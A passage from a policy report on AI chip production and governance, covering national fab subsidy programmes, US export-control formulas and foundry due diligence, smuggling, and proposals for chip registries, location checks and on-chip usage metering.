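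The proposed successor, Chips Act 2.0, includes a leading-edge factory with its own advanced packaging. The European Commission expects this factory to cost €20 billion to €40 billion in public and private money, and suggests pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. It also wants a memory factory for €15 billion to €30 billion, because the EU makes no memory. But the Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) suggest specialities such as low-power or embedded memory, so the factory might not make HBM. The European Parliament and national governments still have to approve the law, and the Commission gave no budget when it presented the plan in June, as Science|Business reported.

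India is building many chip plants, but none for leading-edge chips. In July 2026 its cabinet approved a second programme, Semicon 2.0, worth 1.275 trillion rupees, or about $13 billion (w.media, *India approves US$ 13.23 billion for Semicon 2.0 scheme*, 2026). The government had approved 12 plants under the first programme, of which nine are for packaging chips and only one is for making silicon chips (IANS, *Centre approves ‘Semicon 2.0’ with Rs 1,27,500 crore outlay*). Tata is building that one with the Taiwanese company Powerchip, and it will use processes of 28 nanometres and older. Five of the 12 plants were in production by September (IANS, *India goes for big push towards self-reliance in semiconductors*, 2026). A senior official has described plans for four or five more factories (ANI, *India's Semiconductor Mission 2.0*, 2026).

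The number of chips a country makes is a poor guide to its place in AI. One of the Indian packaging plants, Suchi Semicon in Surat, will have a capacity of more than a billion chips a year, according to PMINDIA, the prime minister's website. That is almost 700 times the number of AI chips Huawei will make in 2026, but Suchi's chips are simple components for products such as cars and power supplies.

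### New designers with old suppliers

South Korea comes closest to making an AI chip domestically. Rebellions, a start-up that merged with a chip company from the SK group in 2024, designed its Rebel-Quad accelerator to be made on Samsung's 4-nanometre process and to use Samsung's HBM. Its rival FuriosaAI, which turned down an $800 million offer from Meta in 2025, has TSMC make its RNGD chip and buys HBM from SK Hynix. Both companies design their chips mainly for running models rather than training them.

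In 2025 the South Korean government announced a fund of 150 trillion won (about $110 billion) for strategic industries, including AI and chips. That October, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the government and large Korean companies. South Korea is therefore buying Nvidia's chips now while supporting its own chip designers. Even a chip made entirely by Samsung depends on ASML's lithography machines and on American equipment and design software.

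Europe's design projects rely openly on foreign factories. SiPearl, a French company, designed the Rhea1 processor for European supercomputers, and TSMC makes it. According to Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026), the EU launched a €525 million initiative for chip design start-ups in November 2026, and European firms earn less than 1 per cent of world revenue in this segment. The Commission has also proposed an €8 billion to €12 billion project for leading-edge design. It would have its chips made through "partnerships with leading foundries" or on European pilot lines, which are small factories for developing and testing new processes.

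The United Kingdom promised up to £1 billion over ten years in its 2023 semiconductor strategy, which concentrates on design, research and specialised materials. In November 2025 the government offered to spend up to £100 million as the first customer for British AI chips. A guaranteed order could help a start-up more than a grant of the same size, because it also gives other buyers some evidence that the chip works. But the order cannot reserve manufacturing capacity at TSMC. Graphcore, once Britain's best-known AI chip company, already belongs to SoftBank.

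India wants a domestic GPU within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*. Peddie believes India has the talent but considers the country's cost estimates unrealistic. He notes that China has spent billions on GPUs without yet catching up. A competitive Indian GPU would also need a foreign foundry, because the technology in India's own factory will be several generations too old.

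### Buyers and hosts in the Gulf

The Gulf states have money and energy but no advanced chip factories. Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025, has agreed to buy chips from Nvidia and AMD. In Abu Dhabi, G42, formerly the main customer of Cerebras, is building a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI and its partners on a site planned for five gigawatts. In November 2025 the US government authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

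These purchases give the Gulf states a lot of computing power on terms that the US government sets. A chip factory would change their position more. In 2024, TSMC and Samsung reportedly discussed building large factories in the United Arab Emirates, but neither has announced one.

The table compares the main programmes. Its last three columns show what an AI chip from each programme would need from abroad, or from a supplier that the US government can regulate.

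| Programme | Target | Funding | Manufacturer | ASML's EUV | US tools | Korean memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Rapidus | 2-nanometre chips from late 2027 | ¥2.6 trillion from the state | Rapidus | Yes | Yes | Yes, or Micron's |
| South Korea: Rebellions, FuriosaAI | Accelerators for running models | Share of a ₩150 trillion fund | Samsung, TSMC | Yes | Yes | Yes, but domestic |
| India: Semicon 2.0 | More factories and packaging; a domestic GPU | ₹1.275 trillion | Tata for older chips; a foreign foundry for the GPU | For the GPU | Yes | For the GPU |
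| EU: Chips Act 2.0 | Leading-edge pilot production in 2030–33 | €20–40 billion, public and private, not yet approved | Not chosen | Yes, but domestic | Yes | Yes, or Micron's |
| US: CHIPS Act | Leading-edge production at home | $39 billion in grants | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Yes | Yes, but domestic | Partly; Micron is American |

### How much independence the money buys

One way to judge a country's independence is by what it could still do if foreign supplies stopped. A country that hosts foreign chips, such as Saudi Arabia, could keep using them until they failed or became uncompetitive. A country with only a chip designer could not get its designs made. Japan's Rapidus could keep making processors only while its spare parts and chemicals lasted, and its customers would soon run out of memory to use with the processors.

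The Commission's evaluation of the first Chips Act found that European sovereignty had "not yet materially improved". The reasons included the loss or delay of major projects, the years it takes to build a factory, a shortage of private capital and weak demand from European buyers. The new proposal is more modest than its language about sovereignty suggests. A European source told Agence Europe that the EU must accept some "interdependence".

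A leading-edge factory would also not reduce Europe's dependence on China for simpler goods. In late 2025 a trade dispute interrupted exports from Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips, and some European companies had to suspend production. China also produces about 90 per cent of the world's gallium, which matters more for power electronics and optical links than for processors. Its gallium exports fell to 3 kilograms worldwide in April 2026, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026). Akimitsu argues that governments could reduce this kind of dependence by paying for refineries, because supply is concentrated in processing rather than in mineral deposits.

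The programmes do offer some insurance against a war or blockade that stops TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Plants in Arizona and Hokkaido could then supply part of the world's needs, if they had packaging and memory. A country that makes something its partners cannot replace also has more influence over them, and the Commission lists greater "indispensability" among its aims. Having a factory may do more to help an ally be consulted about the rules than to help it escape them.

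### More governments to persuade

Joint controls can apply to the companies that sell chipmaking machines or to the foundries that use them. New factories do not weaken controls on the machines, because every leading-edge factory in the table still depends on machines from ASML.

Withholding chipmaking machines, however, cannot make an existing factory refuse one customer while it serves others. Either the government of the country where the factory stands has to impose that rule, or the United States has to impose it on the basis that the factory uses American tools and software.

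Suppose a rule against making chips for a certain buyer works only if every government with a leading-edge foundry enforces it, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. If those governments were Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, the rule would have about an 86 per cent chance of holding that year (0.95³). Adding Japan and Germany would lower that to about 77 per cent (0.95⁵). The 95 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation treats the governments' decisions as independent. Allies tend to act together, so the real fall would probably be smaller, but an extra government cannot make unanimous enforcement more likely unless it also persuades the others to enforce the rule.

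Which governments gain a say over foundry customers matters more than how many do. Japan already makes important chipmaking equipment and is one of the five states in Belfield's proposed agreement, so the coalition would need its cooperation even without Rapidus. A leading-edge factory in India would be a harder test for the coalition, because India did not join Western sanctions on Russia after 2022 and might well refuse American rules about whom its factories may serve.

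Existing partners do not consent automatically either. The Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led framework for AI and supply chains, in 2026. During the visit to Washington when the Netherlands formally joined, its trade minister expressed concern about the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would press allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government evidently wants to cooperate without letting Congress decide its export policy.

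A new foundry also has a stronger motive than TSMC to accept a suspicious order. TSMC has more customers than it can serve, so it loses little by refusing one. Rapidus will have a very expensive factory to fill, and the Japanese state will share its losses. The motive will be strongest in the first years of production, when the company most needs customers and has the least experience in checking who they are.

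Governments can use subsidies to deal with this, because they can attach conditions before they pay. Companies that accept CHIPS Act grants may not substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The Commission wants its proposed factory to guarantee the "traceability of chips", at least for sensitive uses. If governments extended such a condition to every AI processor a subsidised factory made, the factory could supply data to a chip registry from its first day.

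Spreading chip production among allies could make joint control last longer. The factories in Taiwan are currently the most useful place to count AI chips. A single event could destroy them, or China, the target of the controls, could seize them intact. The coalition could then still monitor production at allied factories elsewhere. The governments have a few years to agree on the conditions, since Rapidus will not start selling chips before late 2027 and the European factory will not produce any before 2030.

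## Export rules when there are many chip designers

Few governments have attached such conditions to their factories, so American export controls remain the main limit on who can buy AI chips. Some of these controls apply only to one company's product, so officials have more work whenever a new designer appears. Others apply to any chip above a certain speed, or to the factory that makes it, regardless of who designed it.

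### Four years of revisions

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and keeps revising them.

| Date | Decision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sales of fast AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China | In force, much revised |
| October 2023 | A simpler definition of a fast chip; licences for more countries | In force |
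| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more equipment | In force |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule: licences for AI chips worldwide | Never enforced, now withdrawn |
| January 2025 | Foundry due-diligence rule | In force, tightened in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20; in July Washington promised to grant licences | Sales to China need a licence |
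| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of Nvidia's H200 to China | Licences case by case |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, licences for five more countries, fewer exemptions for foundries | In force since 19 November |

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in its last days. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

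The withdrawal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau thinks buyers there are too likely to pass the chips on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

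### A speed limit for any chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula for deciding which chips need a licence. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main limit is 4,800. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones, so a designer gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision.

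Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, a feature known as sparsity. The TPP formula uses the speed without sparsity, known as the dense speed, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the limit.

If the Bureau limited only speed, a designer could sell several small chips for a customer to connect. The Bureau therefore also uses performance density, TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 is over the limit if its density is at least 5.92. A lower tier with easier conditions starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

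Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. In April 2025 the Bureau told Nvidia directly that the H20 now needed a licence, and told AMD the same about a chip it had designed for China, although it could have lowered the limits for everyone. Writing to companies directly is quick when there are two of them, but with twenty designers, officials would have to study each new product and write to its maker, and a company they had not noticed could keep selling.

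The Bureau went back to a formula for the H200. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies for this review, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, because the formula was written with the H200 in mind but applies to competitors' chips too.

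### Measuring a wafer

Cerebras's Wafer-Scale Engine is an example of how the formula applies to an unusual design. Cerebras advertised 125 petaflops, or 125,000 trillion operations per second, for the third version, the WSE-3. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this is a 16-bit figure with sparsity, and that Cerebras has not disclosed a dense one.

The WSE-3's dense speed can be estimated in two ways. Gwennap, in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, gives 7,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the previous engine, apparently without sparsity, and Cerebras (2024) describes the WSE-3 as twice as fast, which implies 15,000 trillion. The other estimate starts from the WSE-3's 900,000 cores, each of which can work on eight 16-bit numbers at once, according to Lockwood. If each core performs eight multiplications and eight additions per clock cycle,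 at the 1.1 gigahertz that *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports for the earlier engine, the total is about 15,800 trillion. The table uses 15,000 trillion.

| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, dense estimate | 15,000 × 16 | 240,000 | 46,225 | 5.2 |
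| Cerebras WSE-3, advertised speed | 125,000 × 16 | 2,000,000 | 46,225 | 43.3 |
| One of the WSE-3's 84 sections, dense estimate | 179 × 16 | 2,860 | 550 | 5.2 |

The Cerebras engine needs a licence even on the dense estimate, which is 50 times the limit. But its performance density is only about a quarter of the H100's and would not reach the 5.92 threshold. Memory takes up much of the wafer, and the formula counts that area as processor. A designer who cut the wafer into its 84 sections would have chips in the lower tier, and pieces half that size would be under every limit. A buyer could wire the pieces together again, but would lose the very fast connections that make the wafer worth building.

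Cerebras now advertises a faster version, the WSE-3 Turbo, at 250 petaflops. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* rates the Turbo at 56 times the speed of Nvidia's B300, which implies about 4.5 petaflops for the B300. That matches Nvidia's 16-bit figure with sparsity, so the Turbo's figure probably counts sparsity too. If the Turbo's dense speed has also doubled, its performance density is about 10, well over the 5.92 threshold.

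Sparsity matters more for estimates of the world's computing power than for licensing decisions. The 100 exaflops that Cerebras has deployed would equal about 100,000 H100s if the figure refers to dense 16-bit operations. But if Cerebras calculated it from the WSE-3's advertised speed, which assumes sparsity, it represents 800 wafers, equivalent to only about 12,000 H100s in dense arithmetic.

### Limits on memory

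The control on high-bandwidth memory also uses a formula. It covers stacks of DRAM that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, whether or not they follow an industry standard. A current stack delivers roughly 1,000 gigabytes per second from about 120 square millimetres, which is about four times the limit. The control applies only to memory sold on its own. Once a stack is packaged with a processor, officials judge the package by the processor's speed.

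A control on HBM restricts every designer that needs to buy it, however many there are, but it misses chips such as Huawei's 950PR and the WSE-3. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) describes how the WSE-3 keeps 48 kilobytes of memory next to each of its cores. This leaves no separate memory part for a government to withhold. The control would do little to restrict designers who had all planned to avoid HBM.

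### How American law reaches a foreign factory

The US government claims authority over a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Korean designer, even if the chip never enters the United States. It does so through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to a chip made abroad if the chip, the factory that made it or a major part of that factory is the direct product of certain American technology or software. TSMC, Samsung and every other leading-edge foundry use American machines, so the rule covers their AI chips.

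The Bureau argued in 2025 that exceeding its original performance limits was "extremely challenging without the use of U.S. technology, software, and tools". If so, the rule covers a new designer in any country from its first order. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 changes withdrew the diffusion rule but kept the worldwide scope of this rule.

The Commerce Department applied the same reasoning to Huawei's Ascend chips in guidance it announced in May 2025, on the day it gave up the diffusion rule. Chinese foundries use American equipment and designers use American software, so Huawei had probably needed a licence for the chips, and it did not have one. Another provision forbids anyone to buy or use goods they know were produced in breach of the controls. The department first declared that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke the law, then softened this to a warning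 that it risked doing so.

A Malaysian data-centre company that may want Nvidia's chips later has much more to lose by ignoring the warning than a Chinese company that already cannot buy the best American chips. The legal argument also depends on Huawei's use of American tools. If Huawei could make an Ascend with only Chinese software and machines, this rule would not apply to the chip, because it would no longer be a product of American technology.

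### Checking designers through the foundry

A foundry can measure every wafer it makes without knowing who will use the chips. TSMC made dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators despite the 2020 ban because another Chinese chip designer had ordered them. After engineers found the dies in 2024, TSMC stopped supplying that customer and informed the US government. Outside estimates range from two to three million dies, enough for at least a million Ascend 910Cs.

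A foundry with five large customers would probably notice if one of them was acting for someone else. This is harder to notice among a hundred small customers, because start-ups have little history to check and an unfamiliar design would not stand out. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that contracts could forbid foundries from examining a customer's design file, and that the file may not show how fast the finished chip will be. Customers could also have several slower dies packaged together elsewhere to make a chip above the limit.

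Before 2025, the main warning sign was a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limit on processing speed, so a foundry that relied on the transistor count could miss restricted chips with fewer than 50 billion.

The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must assume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre process or finer is a restricted AI chip, unless one of three things is true:

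- The US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer, who states that the chip is below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on the government's list confirms the same.

A foundry can easily estimate the transistor count by multiplying the area of the dies by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. The process Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits about 226 million, so a package reaches 30 billion with about 130 square millimetres of silicon, roughly the size of a phone processor. In borderline cases, the foundry can count more exactly from the design file. The Bureau adds up all the dies in a package, so splitting a processor into several dies does not lower the count.

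But transistor count is only a rough guide to speed. Groq's first chip had 26.8 billion transistors and was rated at 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 6,000. A foundry could have cleared a chip like this by counting its transistors, even though its TPP was above the main limit. The rule is also set to become more generous to chips without HBM, such as this one, allowing them 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The higher allowance makes sense if accelerators need HBM, as they usually do, but some start-ups build theirs around SRAM instead.

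The November 2026 changes narrow this gap. If a designer or its parent company is in China, Russia or another listed country, or in one of the five newly added ones, a low transistor count is no longer enough. Either the designer must be approved or authorised, or the foundry needs a licence. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the changes target Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia, which could order chips in Korea or Taiwan with transistor counts kept just below the limit. Smaller designers without approval had been the main users of these exemptions. A genuine start-up in Singapore designing a modest car chip must now meet the same requirements as a front company.

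### The cost of vetting newcomers

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cerebras. Groq, SambaNova, Etched and Tenstorrent were not on it. Until April 2026, a designer from Taiwan or a listed allied country could count as authorised by agreeing to report through its foundry. Under the 2025 timetable, such a designer now has that status for only 180 days after applying for approval. A company that applied on 13 April had until 10 October to be approved.

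More designers therefore mean more licence applications. Peddie's count of 108 companies selling AI processors suggests that the government could handle them, and the Bureau expected 375 extra applications a year when it wrote the rule. Delay is the greater danger for a start-up, which may lose its place in a foundry's schedule while it waits for a licence.

The Bureau collects reports from foundries because few foundries can make these chips, while far more companies design and package them. Every three months, a foundry must report what it made for each authorised designer, including product names and quantities. It does not have to report on approved designers, so the reports leave out Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which supply nearly all the world's AI computing power. Extending the reports to cover approved designers would require a rule change but no new technology, and would give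 a chip registry much of the data it needs.

### Equipment controls and the allies

Controls on chipmaking equipment apply regardless of who designs the chips. If a Chinese foundry has fewer good machines, it makes fewer chips for Huawei, Cambricon and other designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 list covers deep-ultraviolet lithography machines that align one pattern with the next to within 2.4 nanometres, with a separate entry for those accurate to 1.5. This accuracy matters because SMIC makes its finest patterns in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. The list also includes design software for multipatterning, as well as parts and software that would raise a listed machine's output by more than 1 per cent. Such upgrades could otherwise make up for some of the machines that China cannot buy.

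Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how the December 2024 rule extended US export controls to more equipment made abroad. But the United States exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other partners, relying on their own controls. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines that September. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China.

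The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, concerns equipment and would work regardless of the number of chip designers. Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, was introduced in December 2025 and would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block large arms sales. It would apply only to chips that need an American licence, so it would not affect a Huawei chip made entirely with Chinese tools. Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

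### Smuggling

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and notice if it goes to a third country, but do not themselves provide a way to do either. The scale of smuggling is therefore very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In November 2026 House Democrats were seeking records of a Singapore investigation involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Smugglers have mostly dealt in Nvidia's chips, which are easy to resell because so much software runs on them. As Google and others sell more hardware, investigators will have to trace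 more companies' sales, and features that report a chip's location would have to work on all of these companies' chips.

### Rules that survive new designers

The table shows what each control depends on.

| Control | Acts on | With many designers | Against an independent supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about one product | One designer | Officials need a letter for each chip | No effect |
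| Speed limit | Sellers of any fast chip | Works, but fits unusual designs badly | No effect on its chips |
| HBM control | Memory makers | Misses chips without HBM | No effect once China makes enough HBM |
| Foundry due diligence | Foundries and packagers | Works, with more companies to vet | No effect, because its foundries would not report |
| Foreign direct product rule | Factories with American tools | Works | Lapses when Chinese tools replace the last American ones |
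| Equipment control | Toolmakers | Works | Delays it, but cannot stop it once built |

American law covers the advanced chips SMIC makes for Huawei because SMIC's factories contain American machines, but this has not stopped SMIC from making them. Washington can punish SMIC by cutting off machines, parts and servicing, but each Chinese replacement weakens that punishment. A foundry such as Rapidus, which is in an allied country and depends on foreign suppliers, has strong reasons to comply.

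Equipment controls are thus the only ones in the table that can delay an independent supply chain for long, and they can do so only until the chain is complete. After that, the United States could still put pressure on the chain's foreign customers, for example by refusing Nvidia chips to a company that installs Huawei's. That threat would be strong while Nvidia's chips were several years ahead, but much weaker if buyers could manage without them.

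## Tracking chips and building controls into them

Export rules determine who may buy a chip, but officials seldom learn where it goes afterwards. Governments could track chips with a registry that starts at the factory, or require built-in features that report or limit how the chips run. New suppliers affect these approaches differently, because a registry depends mainly on factories, while built-in features depend mainly on designers.

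### Counting chips at the source

In a registry, the foundry would record how many wafers of each design it makes. The test plant would record how many dies work, and the packaging plant would record how many dies and memory stacks go into finished accelerators. Each accelerator would have a serial number, and its owners would report every move until it reached a data centre. Inspectors would compare the output of each stage with the input of the next.

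A foundry could cheat most easily by under-reporting the share of dies that work. A thousand wafers have room for about 65,000 dies of 800 square millimetres. If 70 per cent work, they supply 22,750 accelerators with two dies each. A foundry that reported 60 per cent would account for only 19,500 and could sell the other 3,250 secretly (both percentages are hypothetical). Inspectors would have to count the rejected dies as well, or watch the testing. They could also check the memory supply, because 3,250 accelerators with eight stacks each need 26,000 stacks of HBM. That check fails for chips without HBM, such as Cerebras's.

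Chip companies have sometimes tracked chips by hand. Employees watched a production run at the factory, travelled with the chips and accounted for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The method is expensive, open to abuse and hard to apply to millions of chips.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow, whereas developers can spread one training run over many sites and a hidden site may be hard to find. Inspectors would first locate the chips, either by watching the factories or by checking what owners declare, and then use cameras to check that none were removed. The leading-edge foundries and HBM makers probably have fewer than 20 relevant factories in total. If each needed 15 inspectors (an invented figure), 300 people could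 cover them all.

### Ten more designers, or one closed network

If ten new designers all ordered from the same foundries, they would add no factories to that list. Inspectors would need to know each new chip's speed and number of dies. They would also have to track more shipments to more buyers, so most of the extra work would come after the chips left the factory.

The list of factories would get longer if newcomers used older ones. Groq used GlobalFoundries, and Cerebras made its first chip on a 16-nanometre process. A registry covering every process that can make a useful accelerator would have to include factories that mostly make chips for cars and household goods.

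A factory network closed to inspectors is a much bigger problem, because the world total then becomes an estimate. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips. If each chip performs like an Ascend 910C, the difference is about 480,000 H100-equivalents, nearly five times Barnett's upper estimate for training a frontier model. Better counting in Taiwan or South Korea would not reduce that uncertainty.

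Other evidence could reduce the uncertainty about what a closed factory produces. Foreign suppliers know how many machines and spare parts they have sold to it, although this helps less as domestic suppliers replace them. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistle-blower programmes and interviews to be effective, and say these could cover chip production. But governments that admit inspectors would reveal secrets to a rival that does not, so if one government keeps its network closed, others might close theirs.

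An incomplete registry could still support export controls. If every open factory took part, officials could at least see whether chips from those factories were disappearing before they reached their declared buyers.

### Location checks

Location checks are the built-in feature closest to wide use. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key stored on the chip, and the server measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

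A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply. If a chip is said to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,000 kilometres from mainland China, and a server there gets its reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A round trip to the mainland would take at least 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow the reply but cannot speed it up, which is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers response time harder to fake than GPS. The method is less precise than GPS but can still tell Malaysia from China. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

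The private key is the weak point, because a smuggler who extracted it could use an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. An owner could also disconnect the chip, and officials would then have to find out whether it had been smuggled or a cable had broken. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* therefore recommends combining these checks with physical inspections. It concludes that they would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

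Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little by itself, because a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is right about remote use, which location checks do not address, but finding a chip in Shenzhen is enough evidence to start an investigation.

### Usage reports, licences and guarantee processors

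The more ambitious features measure or limit computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the feasibility study from April 2026, describes three designs.

The cheapest of the three designs would adapt existing counters. Nvidia's H100 can count its operations and memory accesses and measure its power use. The chip could sign these totals with its private key and send them to a regulator. But engineers built the counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware, so this design is the weakest of the three against an owner determined to cheat.

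A second design gives the chip a licence that runs out with use. Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each hold a computing allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the blocks shut off essential circuits until the owner obtains a new signed licence. Each block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Anyone trying to bypass the limit would have to defeat many blocks, but no single protective case surrounds them.

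The third design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure that might destroy the chip if opened. This processor could count operations, save copies of the chip's memory for a verifier or control which other chips it connects to. Governments could change the rules by updating the processor's software. Nobody has published how much going through a second processor would slow the chip.

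The study classes all three designs as on-chip metering, which it rates as "requires R&D", the third of four levels ranging from currently deployable to speculative. At that level, engineers think a mechanism is plausible but have no working prototype. The table also lists who would have to act and what could happen to chips already in use.

| Feature | Who must build it | Maturity | Chips already sold |
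|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Designer, plus someone to run the servers | Software version feasible soon, according to IAPS | Possible by update if the chip has a protected key |
| Signed usage report | Designer | Requires R&D | Perhaps, with weak security |
| Expiring licence | Designer, plus someone to issue licences | Requires R&D | No, because it needs new circuits |
| FlexHEG | Designer, or a maker of add-on processors | Requires R&D | Yes, in one proposed version |

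Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test that FlexHEG version in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. The feasibility study cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms in general, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. On that estimate, if the work began in January 2027, the features would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

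A small designer would probably take longer. It might also go bankrupt, and its chips would then stop working unless somebody else issued licences for them.

### Why one designer's refusal matters

Training a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. If 7,000 of the chips were instead equally fast ones from a designer that doesn't build in usage meters, the usage reports would total only 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the run would appear to be below the threshold.

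A chip designer that leaves out monitoring may win customers from one that includes it. Monitoring gives buyers nothing they want, and foreign buyers have reason to fear that the feature contains hidden access or a way to switch the chip off. The first designer to add monitoring has to pay for the engineering and also attracts this suspicion.

Nvidia has already faced that suspicion over the H20, a chip with no such feature. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Two months earlier, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to require them. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors, which allow secret access. Beijing also had a commercial motive for complaining, but a tracking law would make the complaint easier to believe. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether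 such measures would preserve global trust in American technology.

Buyers have more to fear from expiring licences than from delay checks. A delay check can be limited to revealing a chip's rough position, but whoever issues an expiring licence can stop the chip by not renewing it.

One reply is to make the feature compulsory. Four American designers supply nearly all the world's AI computing power, so a law binding all four would prevent any of them from gaining an advantage by refusing. Huawei could still advertise chips without American controls, but it cannot meet demand in China. Buyers who dislike the feature therefore have few alternatives for now, but will have more if Chinese production grows.

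Designers could also share an open security module. The feasibility study names OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for the small part of a chip that protects its keys and checks its software. Caliptra began as a joint project of AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so competitors have already worked together on this kind of component. A start-up could copy the module instead of designing its own, and buyers could examine the design for backdoors. They would still need to check that the factory had followed the design, probably by taking sample chips apart. A flaw in a shared module would affect every company that used it.

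Neither reply gives Beijing much reason to agree. It might have more reason to agree to reciprocal adoption, in which the United States and China would put the same module in all their accelerators, including those they kept at home, and let each other test samples. Both governments would then give up the same secrets. Each would also have to protect the module against the other's intelligence services, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips are secure enough for that. The feasibility study suggests a lower standard, borrowed from nuclear inspection, under which a state might tamper with a chip but could not hide the tampering.

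### The Chip Security Act

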